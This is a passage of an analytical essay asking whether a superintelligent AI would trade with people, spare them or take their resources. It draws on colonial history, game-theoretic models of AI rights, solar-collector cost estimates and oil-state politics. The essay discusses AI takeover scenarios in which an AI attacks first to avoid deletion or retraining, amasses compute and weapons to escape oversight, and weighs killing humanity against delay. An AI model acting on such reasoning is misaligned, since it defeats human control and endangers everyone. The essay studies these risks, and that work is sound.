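The historical record partly fits. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, also called *Raid or Trade?*, says that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which warfare took over. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* dates the reversal to about 1840 and links it to the standing army established during the Mexican War. Before there was a standing army, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local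 militias. Afterwards, soldiers fought for it at taxpayers' expense, as in the last row. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, Anderson went further in a later book, arguing that the army needed someone to fight.

The army can't be the whole explanation, since epidemics had also killed a large share of the Native population and made the survivors easier to defeat. And a treaty wasn't always a voluntary sale. *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on land treaties, examines how force affected their terms even when the two sides negotiated them. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020) describes the government's dealings with Native peoples as mostly coercive even when they avoided open war. In 1835, for example, a small group of Cherokee signed away their nation's homeland against the wishes of most of its people. A count of treaties and battles would include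 this as a treaty, although soldiers drove the rest of the Cherokee out in 1838 and thousands died.

In his argument about superintelligence, Yudkowsky writes that Ricardo's law doesn't imply Europe could enrich itself by trading with Native Americans instead of taking their land, because their labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* corrects the wording, noting that Europe could get richer by trading but might get richer still by taking the land.

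Critics of this use of history say it overlooks how much trade there was. Another writer claimed that Europeans hadn't traded much with Native Americans. A reader called this "wildly mistaken", citing furs, deerskins, large land purchases and the use of Native shell beads as legal currency in Massachusetts. The writer replied that the trade was still minor compared with the theft.

The critics are right about the fur trade, which lasted two centuries, but it is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument. The Hudson's Bay Company preferred to trade while it needed hunters and had little use for their land, so someone who saw only its first 150 years could have concluded that stronger parties prefer to trade in general.

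### Would people hire ants?

People who expect a superintelligence to ignore or kill humans often say that "we don't trade with ants". Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, repairing small cracks or checking walls for rot. People can't get this work by force, because killing ants yields only dirt and a few crumbs.

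Grace estimates the cost of one such job, cleaning the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which is $3 worth of sugar. She allows $5, since the ants might need more than bare subsistence to give up foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a carcass in a few weeks, which she estimates means removing about 70 grams of meat a day, and the cafeteria floor collects perhaps 50 grams of crumbs a day. So a colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, leaving aside how customers would react to the ants. At her figure of $35 an hour, $5 would pay a human cleaner for less than nine minutes.

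She concludes that people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them. Ants can't understand an offer, and may not remember a promise they made five minutes ago. If people could offer them a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house, both sides would gain. People and AI can already talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading.

But people can communicate with dogs well enough to give them instructions, and they don't pay dogs a wage. A famous film dog can earn its trainer a fortune and get biscuits in return. People can also breed dogs to be more obedient, and thousands of years of such breeding have turned wolves into dogs. So communication lets a stronger party give orders as well as trade. Many dogs live well because their owners love them, but that has more to do with whether an AI would care about people than with whether it would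 trade with them.

Honeybees are closer to trading partners. A beekeeper provides a hive and sometimes sugar, and takes honey. A colony can leave an intolerable hive, so the beekeeper has some reason to treat the bees well. But some beekeepers clip the queen's wing to make leaving harder, and the beekeeper keeps the rent when farmers hire hives to pollinate their crops.

People could also stop being useful altogether. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people can at some point, whereas ants can do things that people can't. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. She points out that even a creature with no skills can be worth paying to get out of the way. But as with land, nobody would pay more than it would cost to remove the creature by force.

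Whether the stronger side trades also depends on how far ahead it plans. One defender of trade argues that if people could make a deal with mosquitoes, supplying them with cattle blood would be cheaper than eradicating them. Suppose the blood cost $1 billion a year and eradication cost $20 billion. After 20 years, the deal would have cost more than eradication, and a superintelligence might plan much further ahead than that.

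### A contract with an AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a detailed case that law could keep the two sides trading. Peter Salib is a law professor and Simon Goldstein a philosopher. They begin with today's law, under which an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner will want to delete or retrain it, so it has a reason to attack first. They give each side two choices, with the AI's payoff first:

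| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

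A right not to be deleted might not be enough to solve the problem. People could still make the AI work for them, and it would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting. People would want to keep more than the 3,000 they'd get by leaving it alone. A deal is possible because these demands total just over 4,000 and the two sides have 5,000 to share, the payoff to a lone attacker. If that payoff were 3,999, no deal could satisfy both. People also give something up by respecting the right, so the AI may doubt that they will respect it for long. A superintelligence that promised to leave people alone would face the same doubt, since it would have to give up resources to keep the promise.

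Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then buy computing power from people by selling them a vaccine, and both would be better off. In the model, each trade gives both sides 3. That is far less than 5,000, but the two sides can repeat the trade, and after 1,667 trades each has 5,001. An attack would end the trading, so neither side would gain by attacking.

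This result depends on both sides caring a great deal about the future. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trading is the better choice only if the drop per trade is below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that if future gains counted for less, the two sides would generally just need more trades, but above that rate no number of trades is enough. An AI that expected to need people for only a few more years might not value later trades at all.

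Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both sides attacking is still a stable outcome, because neither wants to be the only one that doesn't. If trade is worth 5,001, a 0.1% chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking first the better choice. If it is worth 20,000, trading is better until the chance of an attack reaches about 94%. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious violence today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them stocks to trade. But a superintelligence might be able to do without people more completely than either side could do without the other in these cases.

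Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal for AIs whose abilities fall within a wide range around human level. Like Smith, they think trade could continue long after AI is better than people at everything, provided the AI is short of something people don't need, such as computer chips. An AI short of energy would rather seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark." If an AI could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and would gain nothing from trading with them, they think giving it rights would make no difference.

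Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, is more optimistic. He argues that an AI that can own property and earn wages doesn't need to take over the world, even if it wants something as strange as paperclips, because it can get a job and buy them. A coup might fail, the AI's allies might expose the plot, and war destroys wealth. He also thinks AIs would want to protect the rule of law, because each will eventually be obsolete and so has a reason to oppose robbing the obsolete. People could live off their investments in the meantime. In another discussion, he points out that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would gain too little.

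### What the stronger side could do with it

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives the best reason to think an AI could gain a lot by taking what people have. In his example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for half the energy needed to make them, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules the person used, it could make 500 videos.

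If the person makes 100 videos a day, the AI gains 1,000 joules from the day's trade, enough for another 50 videos. Seizing the person's energy would give it enough for 50,000. Armstrong says the AI would try this even with one chance in fifty thousand of success. That seems too low on his own figures, because the AI could lose the 50 videos it gains from trade if the attempt failed. But the attempt would still be worth making at anything better than one chance in a thousand.

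Now suppose the AI becomes more efficient at both jobs while the person and the price stay the same:

| AI's energy per video | Gain from a day's trade | Gain from seizing a day's energy | Worth trying if the odds are better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 joules | 50 videos | 50,000 videos | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 joules | 50 videos | 500,000 videos | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 joules | 50 videos | 5,000,000 videos | 1 in 100,000 |

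The AI can gain at most 100 videos a day from this trade, because that is all the person makes, but that limit doesn't apply to what the AI could do with the person's energy.

This matters for Salib and Goldstein's 1,667 trades because their model gives an attacker a single payoff of 5,000 and then ends, while a real attacker could keep using what it seized. Suppose the AI loses 2,000 by attacking, then earns 10 a round from the captured resources, when trade would have earned it 3. After 286 rounds it is better off than if it had traded, and its lead grows every round. A long future therefore favours trade only if people's work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use.

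Salib and Goldstein could reply that Armstrong's example makes energy the one thing everybody needs. If the AI were short only of chips, people's farmland and electricity might be nearly worthless to it. Something similar happened on the Bay of Fundy, in eastern Canada, where French settlers known as Acadians lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. They farmed mostly tidal marshes that they had drained with dykes, so they took little land that the Mi'kmaq used. The peace ended in 1755, when British forces deported most of the Acadians.

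But an AI that can build chip factories can turn land and energy into chips, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at that. Salib and Goldstein suggest that it might end an energy shortage by inventing fusion power. That would help people only until the AI found a use for the extra energy.

Costa Rica is a weaker comparison for the same reason. Armstrong points out that much of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which are hard to capture intact, and that invaders can't usually use what they capture thousands of times better than its owners could. The invading country's own voters would also have to accept the war.

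Barnett is still right that a peaceful deal is less wasteful than a war. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peace that gave each of them more than that. If an AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect about 98% from fighting. It would accept a peace only if people kept less than about 2%. People might live very well on 2% of a much richer world, but the AI would have less reason to leave them even that much as its weapons improved.

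### Who would make the AI keep its contracts?

Ordinary contracts work because courts can call on police who are stronger than either party. Salib and Goldstein accept that courts couldn't enforce an agreement between people and AI not to destroy each other, because whoever broke it would leave no court for the other side to sue in. They expect contracts for vaccines and computing power to be small enough for courts to handle. But a court can fine an AI for not delivering a vaccine only if the AI lets the court keep operating, so these smaller contracts depend on the agreement that no court can enforce.

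In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The Cherokee still lost the land within six years, because the government that should have enforced the ruling wanted them gone. They had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, so they were productive enough to trade with.

Barnett's hope that AIs would protect the rule of law has a similar problem, because law can protect one group's property very well and another's badly. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022) argues that historians often credit American growth to secure private property and abundant land but write too little about how the country took that land from its owners. AIs could likewise respect each other's property and keep a rule against robbing obsolete AIs without giving people the same protection.

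Even when a society needs its traders, some of its members can gain by robbing them if others bear the loss. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and used the assets it seized to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal because they couldn't recover loans once a borrower was in prison. This hurt the country, but the Inquisition kept the money. Similarly, if there were many AIs, one could gain by seizing a city's power stations even if AIs as a whole lost valuable customers.

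AIs might also police each other. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their own code and of the computing power they need to exist. It argues that AIs would have reason to stay loyal to this arrangement, partly because they would need protection from one another. If this worked, an AI that robbed people would have to worry about AIs that wanted to keep property safe.

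For a while, Native nations had some leverage over France and Britain because officials from both empires competed for them as allies and suppliers of fur. But when Britain made peace with France in 1763 and with the United States in 1783, the governments transferred huge areas of Native land by treaty without consulting the people who lived there. Rival AIs could also reach agreements that harm people, unless at least one of the AIs needed people or cared about them.

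The remaining option is for people to keep some power of their own. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off-switch needn't work every time to make an attack less worthwhile for an AI, and that the same is true of a system for destroying resources the AI wanted to capture. Some experts fear that giving AIs rights would make an off-switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict with each other, and that courts could likewise balance an AI's rights against people's safety.

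That could work while people can still switch the AI off. Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI might use its wages to buy computing power, weapons or influence until it no longer had to fear people. They would therefore forbid it to improve itself without human oversight, make it report how it uses its computing power, and base the punishment for a violation on how much it helped the AI towards uncontrollable power instead of on the harm done so far. An AI that didn't care about people would gain more from breaking these rules than from breaking any others, and people would have to catch it while their courts could still punish it.

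## The price of sunlight: sparing people who do no work

Even if courts couldn't protect people and an AI wanted nothing they could sell, people might survive because Earth is a small part of what a superintelligence could use. Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, argues that AI would prefer to be in space, since machines work best in a cold vacuum and poorly in wet conditions. He sees no reason for an AI to compete with people for Earth, because they need little energy by the standards of an advanced civilisation.

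Yudkowsky answered a version of this argument in 2024. He imagined a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for the light that Earth now receives. Earth catches a disc of sunlight with its own radius R, about 6,400 km. At Earth's distance D, about 150 million km, the Sun's light spreads over a whole sphere. Earth's share is

πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)²,

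or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of $170 billion, which was roughly the fortune of the French luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Likewise, an AI that left the gap would have slightly less energy for whatever it wanted, so it would need some reason to accept the loss.

Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in the comparison. Yudkowsky replied that he meant something narrower. Arnault would spend $77 on a goal he cared about, as would people with far less money, but we can infer very little about his goals from his wealth. The comparison proves that an AI wouldn't have a motive to spare people just because doing so would take few resources, but the AI could have another motive.

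The comparison is partly unfair to humanity. Arnault can't give everyone $77, because 8 billion such gifts would cost over three times his fortune, whereas humanity needs only one Earth. People would also be asking to keep something they already have. One reader imagined Arnault taking over a company that earned its founder $77 a year and making it enormously profitable, after which the founder asks for the $77 as a pension. Refusing would seem heartless to us because we care about fairness, but whether the AI would care about it is the point in dispute.

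### A gap that keeps up with Earth

The $77 pays for a gap that stays in line with Earth. But Earth takes a year to go round the Sun, while a collector at Mercury's distance takes 88 days, so each collector would have to get out of the way whenever it passed in front of Earth, perhaps by turning edge-on. It would be simpler to leave a band empty all the way round, wide enough for Earth's light at any time of year. The band would take up R/D of the sphere, or about 4 parts in 100,000, which comes to about $7 million of Arnault's money.

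Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is over 100 times as wide as Earth, and light from its edges has to reach Earth too. For collectors at Mercury's distance, the band would have to be about 860,000 km wide.

| What the AI leaves clear | Share of the sphere | Arnault's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that follows Earth, with the Sun as a point | 4.5 in 10 billion | $77 |
| A permanent band, with the Sun as a point | 4 in 100,000 | $7 million |
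| A permanent band, with the Sun at its real size | 7 in 1,000 | $1.3 billion |

The last figure is the most sunlight the AI could lose because of the band, since it could put more collectors further out to catch the light that misses Earth. It would also have to protect Earth from heat. If the collectors turned a third of the Sun's light into useful work, they would give off the rest as infrared radiation. Earth would absorb nearly as much energy from this infrared as it now absorbs from sunlight, which would warm the planet by around 50°C.

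Yudkowsky's point still holds, since an AI with no motive to spare people wouldn't pay even $77. But this changes how strong the AI's motive would have to be. An AI willing to spend a millionth of the Sun's energy on people would have a budget of $170,000 in Arnault's terms. That would cover the moving gap but not a permanent band, so the AI would have to care enough to do the more careful engineering the moving gap requires. If it could also reach other stars, perhaps 10^20 of them, a millionth of its total resources would cover any of these designs many times over.

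### A month's delay and a daily ration

Waste heat might make Earth unlivable long before anyone surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and the philosopher Anders Sandberg estimated that self-copying machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years to build the collectors. Earth's sunlight would barely change for the first 27 years. People now use about a ten-thousandth as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. But if an AI's industry on Earth doubled that use every year, its waste heat would match the incoming sunlight after about 13 years.

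*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the Sun's energy and burn the plants and animals for more. People might also build a second superintelligence that could threaten the first. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by more like a month than a year. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies the AI could reach today would be out of reach after a delay. Christiano estimates that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone.

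Guarding against a second superintelligence would add little to the resources needed to spare people. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, points out that several AI guards per person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive. In the account of when an AI would keep a worker, R would be small, and U and O would be tiny shares of the AI's resources.

They wouldn't be tiny at first. By one estimate, feeding everyone costs about 1% of the world's current output. That is less than 40 cents per person per day, enough for grain and not much else. Suppose an AI controls a fully automated economy as large as today's, which would double every year if it reinvested everything. If it instead gives people a fixed amount each year, its economy still ends up doubling every year, but it always runs somewhat behind where it would have been:

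| What people get each year, as a share of today's output | How far the AI falls behind |
|---|---|
| 1% (basic food) | 5 days |
| 10% | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 80% (roughly what people consume now) | 2.3 years |

Feeding humanity forever would set an AI back five days, but providing today's standard of living would set it back more than two years. An AI that controlled only a tenth as much industry would lose eight weeks by providing the food. It might do better to leave people their farms and give up whatever else it could have done with the land. After the AI's output had been doubling for twenty years, the basic ration would take only one part in 100 million of it.

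Rivals can make even a short delay unacceptable to an AI. If two AIs' industries both double every month, the AI that waits a month to spare people ends up with half as much industry as the other. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, adds that an impatient AI might refuse to wait. But he notes that such an AI would have less reason to take over, because it would care less about what it could do afterwards.

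### Caring a little

With V at zero, people's survival depends on any value the AI places on them apart from their work, the term that the account of employment left out. If sparing them takes a billionth of its resources, the AI doesn't need to value them much to do so.

Christiano thinks it quite plausible that an AI would care that much. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and many other things that bring them no profit. He estimates that they would give well over a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. People became somewhat kind even though evolution had no such goal, whereas AI systems learn by imitating people, and their developers reward them for being considerate. He argues that it would be odd to be confident that these systems will be a million times less kind than humans.

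Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85% chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or because someone else would reward it for doing so. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. He still expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction, partly because the AI might kill many people while taking over. One reader of his notes put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10% to 15%, a gap wide enough to suggest that nobody has much evidence.

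In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are almost never the most efficient means to a goal. This is a good argument against the idea that people will stay useful, but it matters less if people are part of the goal. For example, someone who wants her grandmother to be happy doesn't ask whether her grandmother is an efficient means to anything.

If an AI's goals were drawn at random from all possible goals, they would almost never include people. But companies train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing and then reward them for acting on human values, so "free people getting what they want" must be a far more common idea in that training than in a random list of goals. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement. They suspect that picking up preferences from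 whatever one hears about is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. Even if an AI did pick up this preference, they expect its other preferences to distort it. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals.

The way companies train AI is a good reason to reject the comparison with a random draw. But it doesn't show that an AI's care for people would last, and the human writing an AI learns from isn't only about kindness. If an AI could absorb a slight wish for people to flourish, it could also absorb a slight enjoyment of power over them. Because so little is at stake for the AI, a very weak preference for or against people could decide their fate.

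An AI that cares a little about people may still refuse to give up even a tiny share of what it can reach to spare them. The same reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid that. But suppose the delay from sparing them would make it lose a galaxy of 100 billion stars. That galaxy is worth 100 trillion points, so the AI would kill everyone, even if the galaxy were only a billionth of what it could reach. It would spare people if its billionth galaxy were worth much less to it than its first, in the way that a rich person hardly notices another dollar. We don't know which kind of AI anyone will build.

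### More interesting than rocks

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, hopes an AI's curiosity will protect people. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an AI whose mission was to understand the universe would want to see what became of humanity. He called Mars "kind of boring" next to Earth because it has only rocks. By his reasoning, killing everyone would give the AI very few extra robots or solar cells, and it would lose the information people provide.

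Patel doubted that people were the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that a few more identical robots wouldn't be as interesting as people. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from each other. He thinks Musk should compare people with everything the AI could build, including things designed to interest it, rather than with rocks. He also notes that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humanity's future easiest to predict if humans were extinct.

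Musk's argument is stronger if the AI has plenty of room. An AI that fills a million planets with a million different experiments could keep people as long as they were among the million most interesting options. Patel suggested something similar, with people staying on Earth while many kinds of robots got their own star systems.

That depends on the AI being curious in a human way. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, also from the book's supplement, argues that an AI could go out of its way to learn new things without feeling anything like human curiosity. Such an AI might study people only until it had learned what it needed.

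An AI's interest in people also wouldn't guarantee kindness. Musk mentioned that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees when they could have wiped them out, but people have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories because they found them interesting. Mowshowitz asks whether anyone would enjoy living in a world that an AI had made as interesting as possible to itself. Wars and disasters are more eventful than a century of peace. Musk doesn't expect people to control an AI far more intelligent than they are, so they couldn't count on stopping an experiment they disliked.

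### People as information

An AI might spare people because it could later discover a use for them. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, points out that an AI about to turn planets into computers will soon know much more than it does now, and might then regret having destroyed the only known source of something. The appeal grants that the AI might be able to recreate people and their environment, but says this would probably take a lot of resources.

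Suppose that preserving Earth takes 1 unit of the AI's resources, and that there is one chance in 1,000 that the AI will later find people to be worth 5,000 units. Keeping people is worth 5 units on average, so the AI should keep them. But suppose that it could instead use 0.01 units to scan everyone's brain and a sample of every species, and that the scans would preserve 90% of the value. The scans are worth 4.5 units on average, so preserving Earth as well would add only 0.5 units of value and take 1 unit of resources. The AI should make the scans and use the planet for something else.

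The argument is therefore a reason to keep people alive only if records of them would lose much of what makes them valuable. A record can't show what people would have done next, which is what interests Musk. But a superintelligence could probably find that out by running the scans. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this possibility in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, and don't think a future as brains in amber or a digital file would be good.

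### Someone might be watching

An AI that had defeated humanity might still worry about meeting someone more powerful. Aliens might refuse to trust an AI that had killed its makers, or might pay it to keep humans alive. The AI might even suspect that its victory was part of a test.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) turns that suspicion into a plan. If people succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values, David Matolcsi wants them to run many simulations of worlds like ours, in which a misaligned AI takes over. Any simulated AI that leaves people alone would get ten planets in the real universe. An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether its own world is real or one of these simulations. If it is real, sparing people costs it one planet. If p is the chance that it is in such a simulation, an AI that only wants as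 many planets as possible should spare people when

10p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the reward were 1,000 planets, a chance of one in 1,000 would be enough. The AI would have to commit itself before it became clever enough to detect the simulation. One reason Matolcsi published the plan was so that a future AI might read it and take the possibility seriously.

The plan needs people to succeed in some worlds so that they can trade resources for human survival in others. Soares, who had argued against similar ideas in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, doubts that enough worlds would succeed. If success depended on 75 coin tosses all coming up heads, only about one world in 4 × 10^22 would succeed. He estimates that people there would struggle to secure a single star for the worlds that failed, even if they offered everything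 they had. They might also prefer to use their planets for something else.

Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are so bad, and says a small number of willing people, himself included, could provide the resources for the simulations. That is a reasonable answer to the second objection. The first is harder to settle, because nobody knows how to estimate p. An AI might also imagine simulators who would reward it for something else. Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants would have more reason than most to simulate this moment in history.

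So an AI that didn't care about people could still spare them out of caution, but only if it took rather speculative reasoning seriously. Matolcsi himself says the plan is no reason to become complacent. Even if it worked perfectly, people would keep one planet and lose the rest of the universe.

### Kept, but in what condition?

All these motives could lead an AI to keep people without treating them well. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while its industry boiled the oceans would take less, and keeping only digital copies of them might take about a trillionth. If so, an AI willing to devote only a trillionth of its resources to people would have enough to keep the copies but not to preserve Earth. Greenblatt counts being scanned and kept only as a digital copy as death for people who wouldn't accept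 it even on reflection.

Yudkowsky's own figures show how little of Earth such an AI would have to spare to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts of food energy. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth, or a thirtieth of a cent if Arnault's fortune stands for the Sun's whole output. Sparing the forests, the oceans and nearly all the rest of the sunlight would go beyond what this requires. An AI that valued the human species more than individual people could use even less energy by keeping only a few thousand of them.

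A superintelligence might also want to change people. People who love nature would still gladly get rid of the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that liked people to make similar improvements to them. It could make them calmer or more grateful. Horse breeders can be fond of their animals and still change them by choosing which ones reproduce.

Even an AI that wanted people to have what they wanted could ruin their lives. If it granted every wish, someone might wish for everyone's destruction. If it enforced the values of the 2020s forever, people could never correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine it moving everyone into a simulation and not intervening when the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator. They offer these as examples of the many ways an AI could care about people badly, not as predictions.

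Christiano thinks decent treatment is easier than they make it sound. When ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates what they are doing, they try something else. An AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people didn't want it to kill or rewire them. Soares answered that people might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. But the discussion moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and alter them.

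Asking people what they want would rule out the crudest of these outcomes, but the AI would also have to accept inconvenient answers. If people asked for Earth as it is, with room for their children and the freedom to change their minds, an AI that cared just enough to keep them alive in shelters could fully understand the request and still refuse it.

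## Oil states: rulers who do not need their people's labour

If an AI let people live without needing their work, it would have a kind of power over them that some governments already partly have. Where oil pays for the state, a ruler can do without most people's labour and taxes. Political scientists call such countries rentier states because they live on rents, or income from owning something valuable. How their people fare is imperfect evidence of how people might live under an AI, or under the humans who own one.

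### Why rulers bargain

Governments funded by taxes need people who earn money and mostly pay willingly, and governments that fight wars need soldiers who follow orders. In early modern England and France, people began to demand a say in government when their kings tried to raise taxes. Rulers with oil revenue have less reason to ask their people for anything.

Suppose a state takes in 100 a year and spends 10 of it on schools. If the ruler closed the schools, people would eventually earn less and pay a quarter less tax. If 80 of the 100 comes from taxes, the ruler would save 10 and lose 20, so the schools stay open. If only 8 comes from taxes and the other 92 from oil, the ruler would save 10 and lose 2, and so gain 8 by closing them.

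The second ruler might still keep the schools open for fear of a revolt. If closing them raised the yearly risk of a successful revolt by more than about 8 percentage points, the added risk would outweigh the saving.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, lists other things a ruler can do with oil money, such as buying off opponents and paying for more police. He also quotes John Waterbury, a sceptic who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, and who said heavy taxes had led to revolts instead. But *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes an experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, while a windfall didn't.

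### Does oil go with less democracy?

Ross used figures from 113 states between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each state had been five years earlier. In 1995, oil exports were worth about 45% of national output in Kuwait and Nigeria. He estimated that this level of dependence on oil would lower a state's score by about 1.5 points on a 10-point scale of democracy.

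Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the idea that being needed matters, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private owners. But when Ross accounted for how much each state raised from personal and company taxes, the effect of oil shrank by 17%, so bargaining over taxes seems to explain only a small part of it.

Ross also reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that essentially compares each country with itself over time.

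Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used comparisons of this kind, with records going back to 1800, and concluded that there was no resource curse. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, eight had less democracy as resource income rose and 19 had more. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. The first was that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil changed much more. The second was that governments received hardly any oil money for most of the period since 1800. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when many governments seized the industry. One study puts the governments' share at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by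 1974.

Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the oil had been there all along and the difference appeared only once rulers controlled the income from it. But Andersen and Ross calculate that oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation over time in oil producers' democracy scores since the mid-1980s, or 4.5% if it affects only dictatorships.

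A later analysis that pooled 29 studies also found that oil reduces democracy. Ross reports in his 2015 review that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

Latin America is an exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, dictatorships in the region were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. The political scientist Thad Dunning thinks that in very unequal countries, oil money reassures the rich that a democratic majority won't take their property. AI seems less likely to reassure them, because most of its profits would belong to them.

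Studies disagree about whether oil weakens states that are already democratic. Elections may work less well when governments get their money from sources other than their own voters. In Brazil, a 10% rise in federal transfers to a town went with a 10 to 12 percentage point rise in corruption uncovered by random audits. Mayors also won re-election more often, and the candidates were less educated.

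### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Averages hide enormous differences between oil states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare two dictatorships. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
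| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a "token tax" on AI, says most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's figures make that very hard to believe. Most people in Equatorial Guinea do live in abject poverty, because the president's small circle keeps the oil money.

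Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, and share oil money when they see a threat to their rule. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. On this account, Omanis got good public services because Qaboos feared what they might do otherwise, even though he didn't need their taxes.

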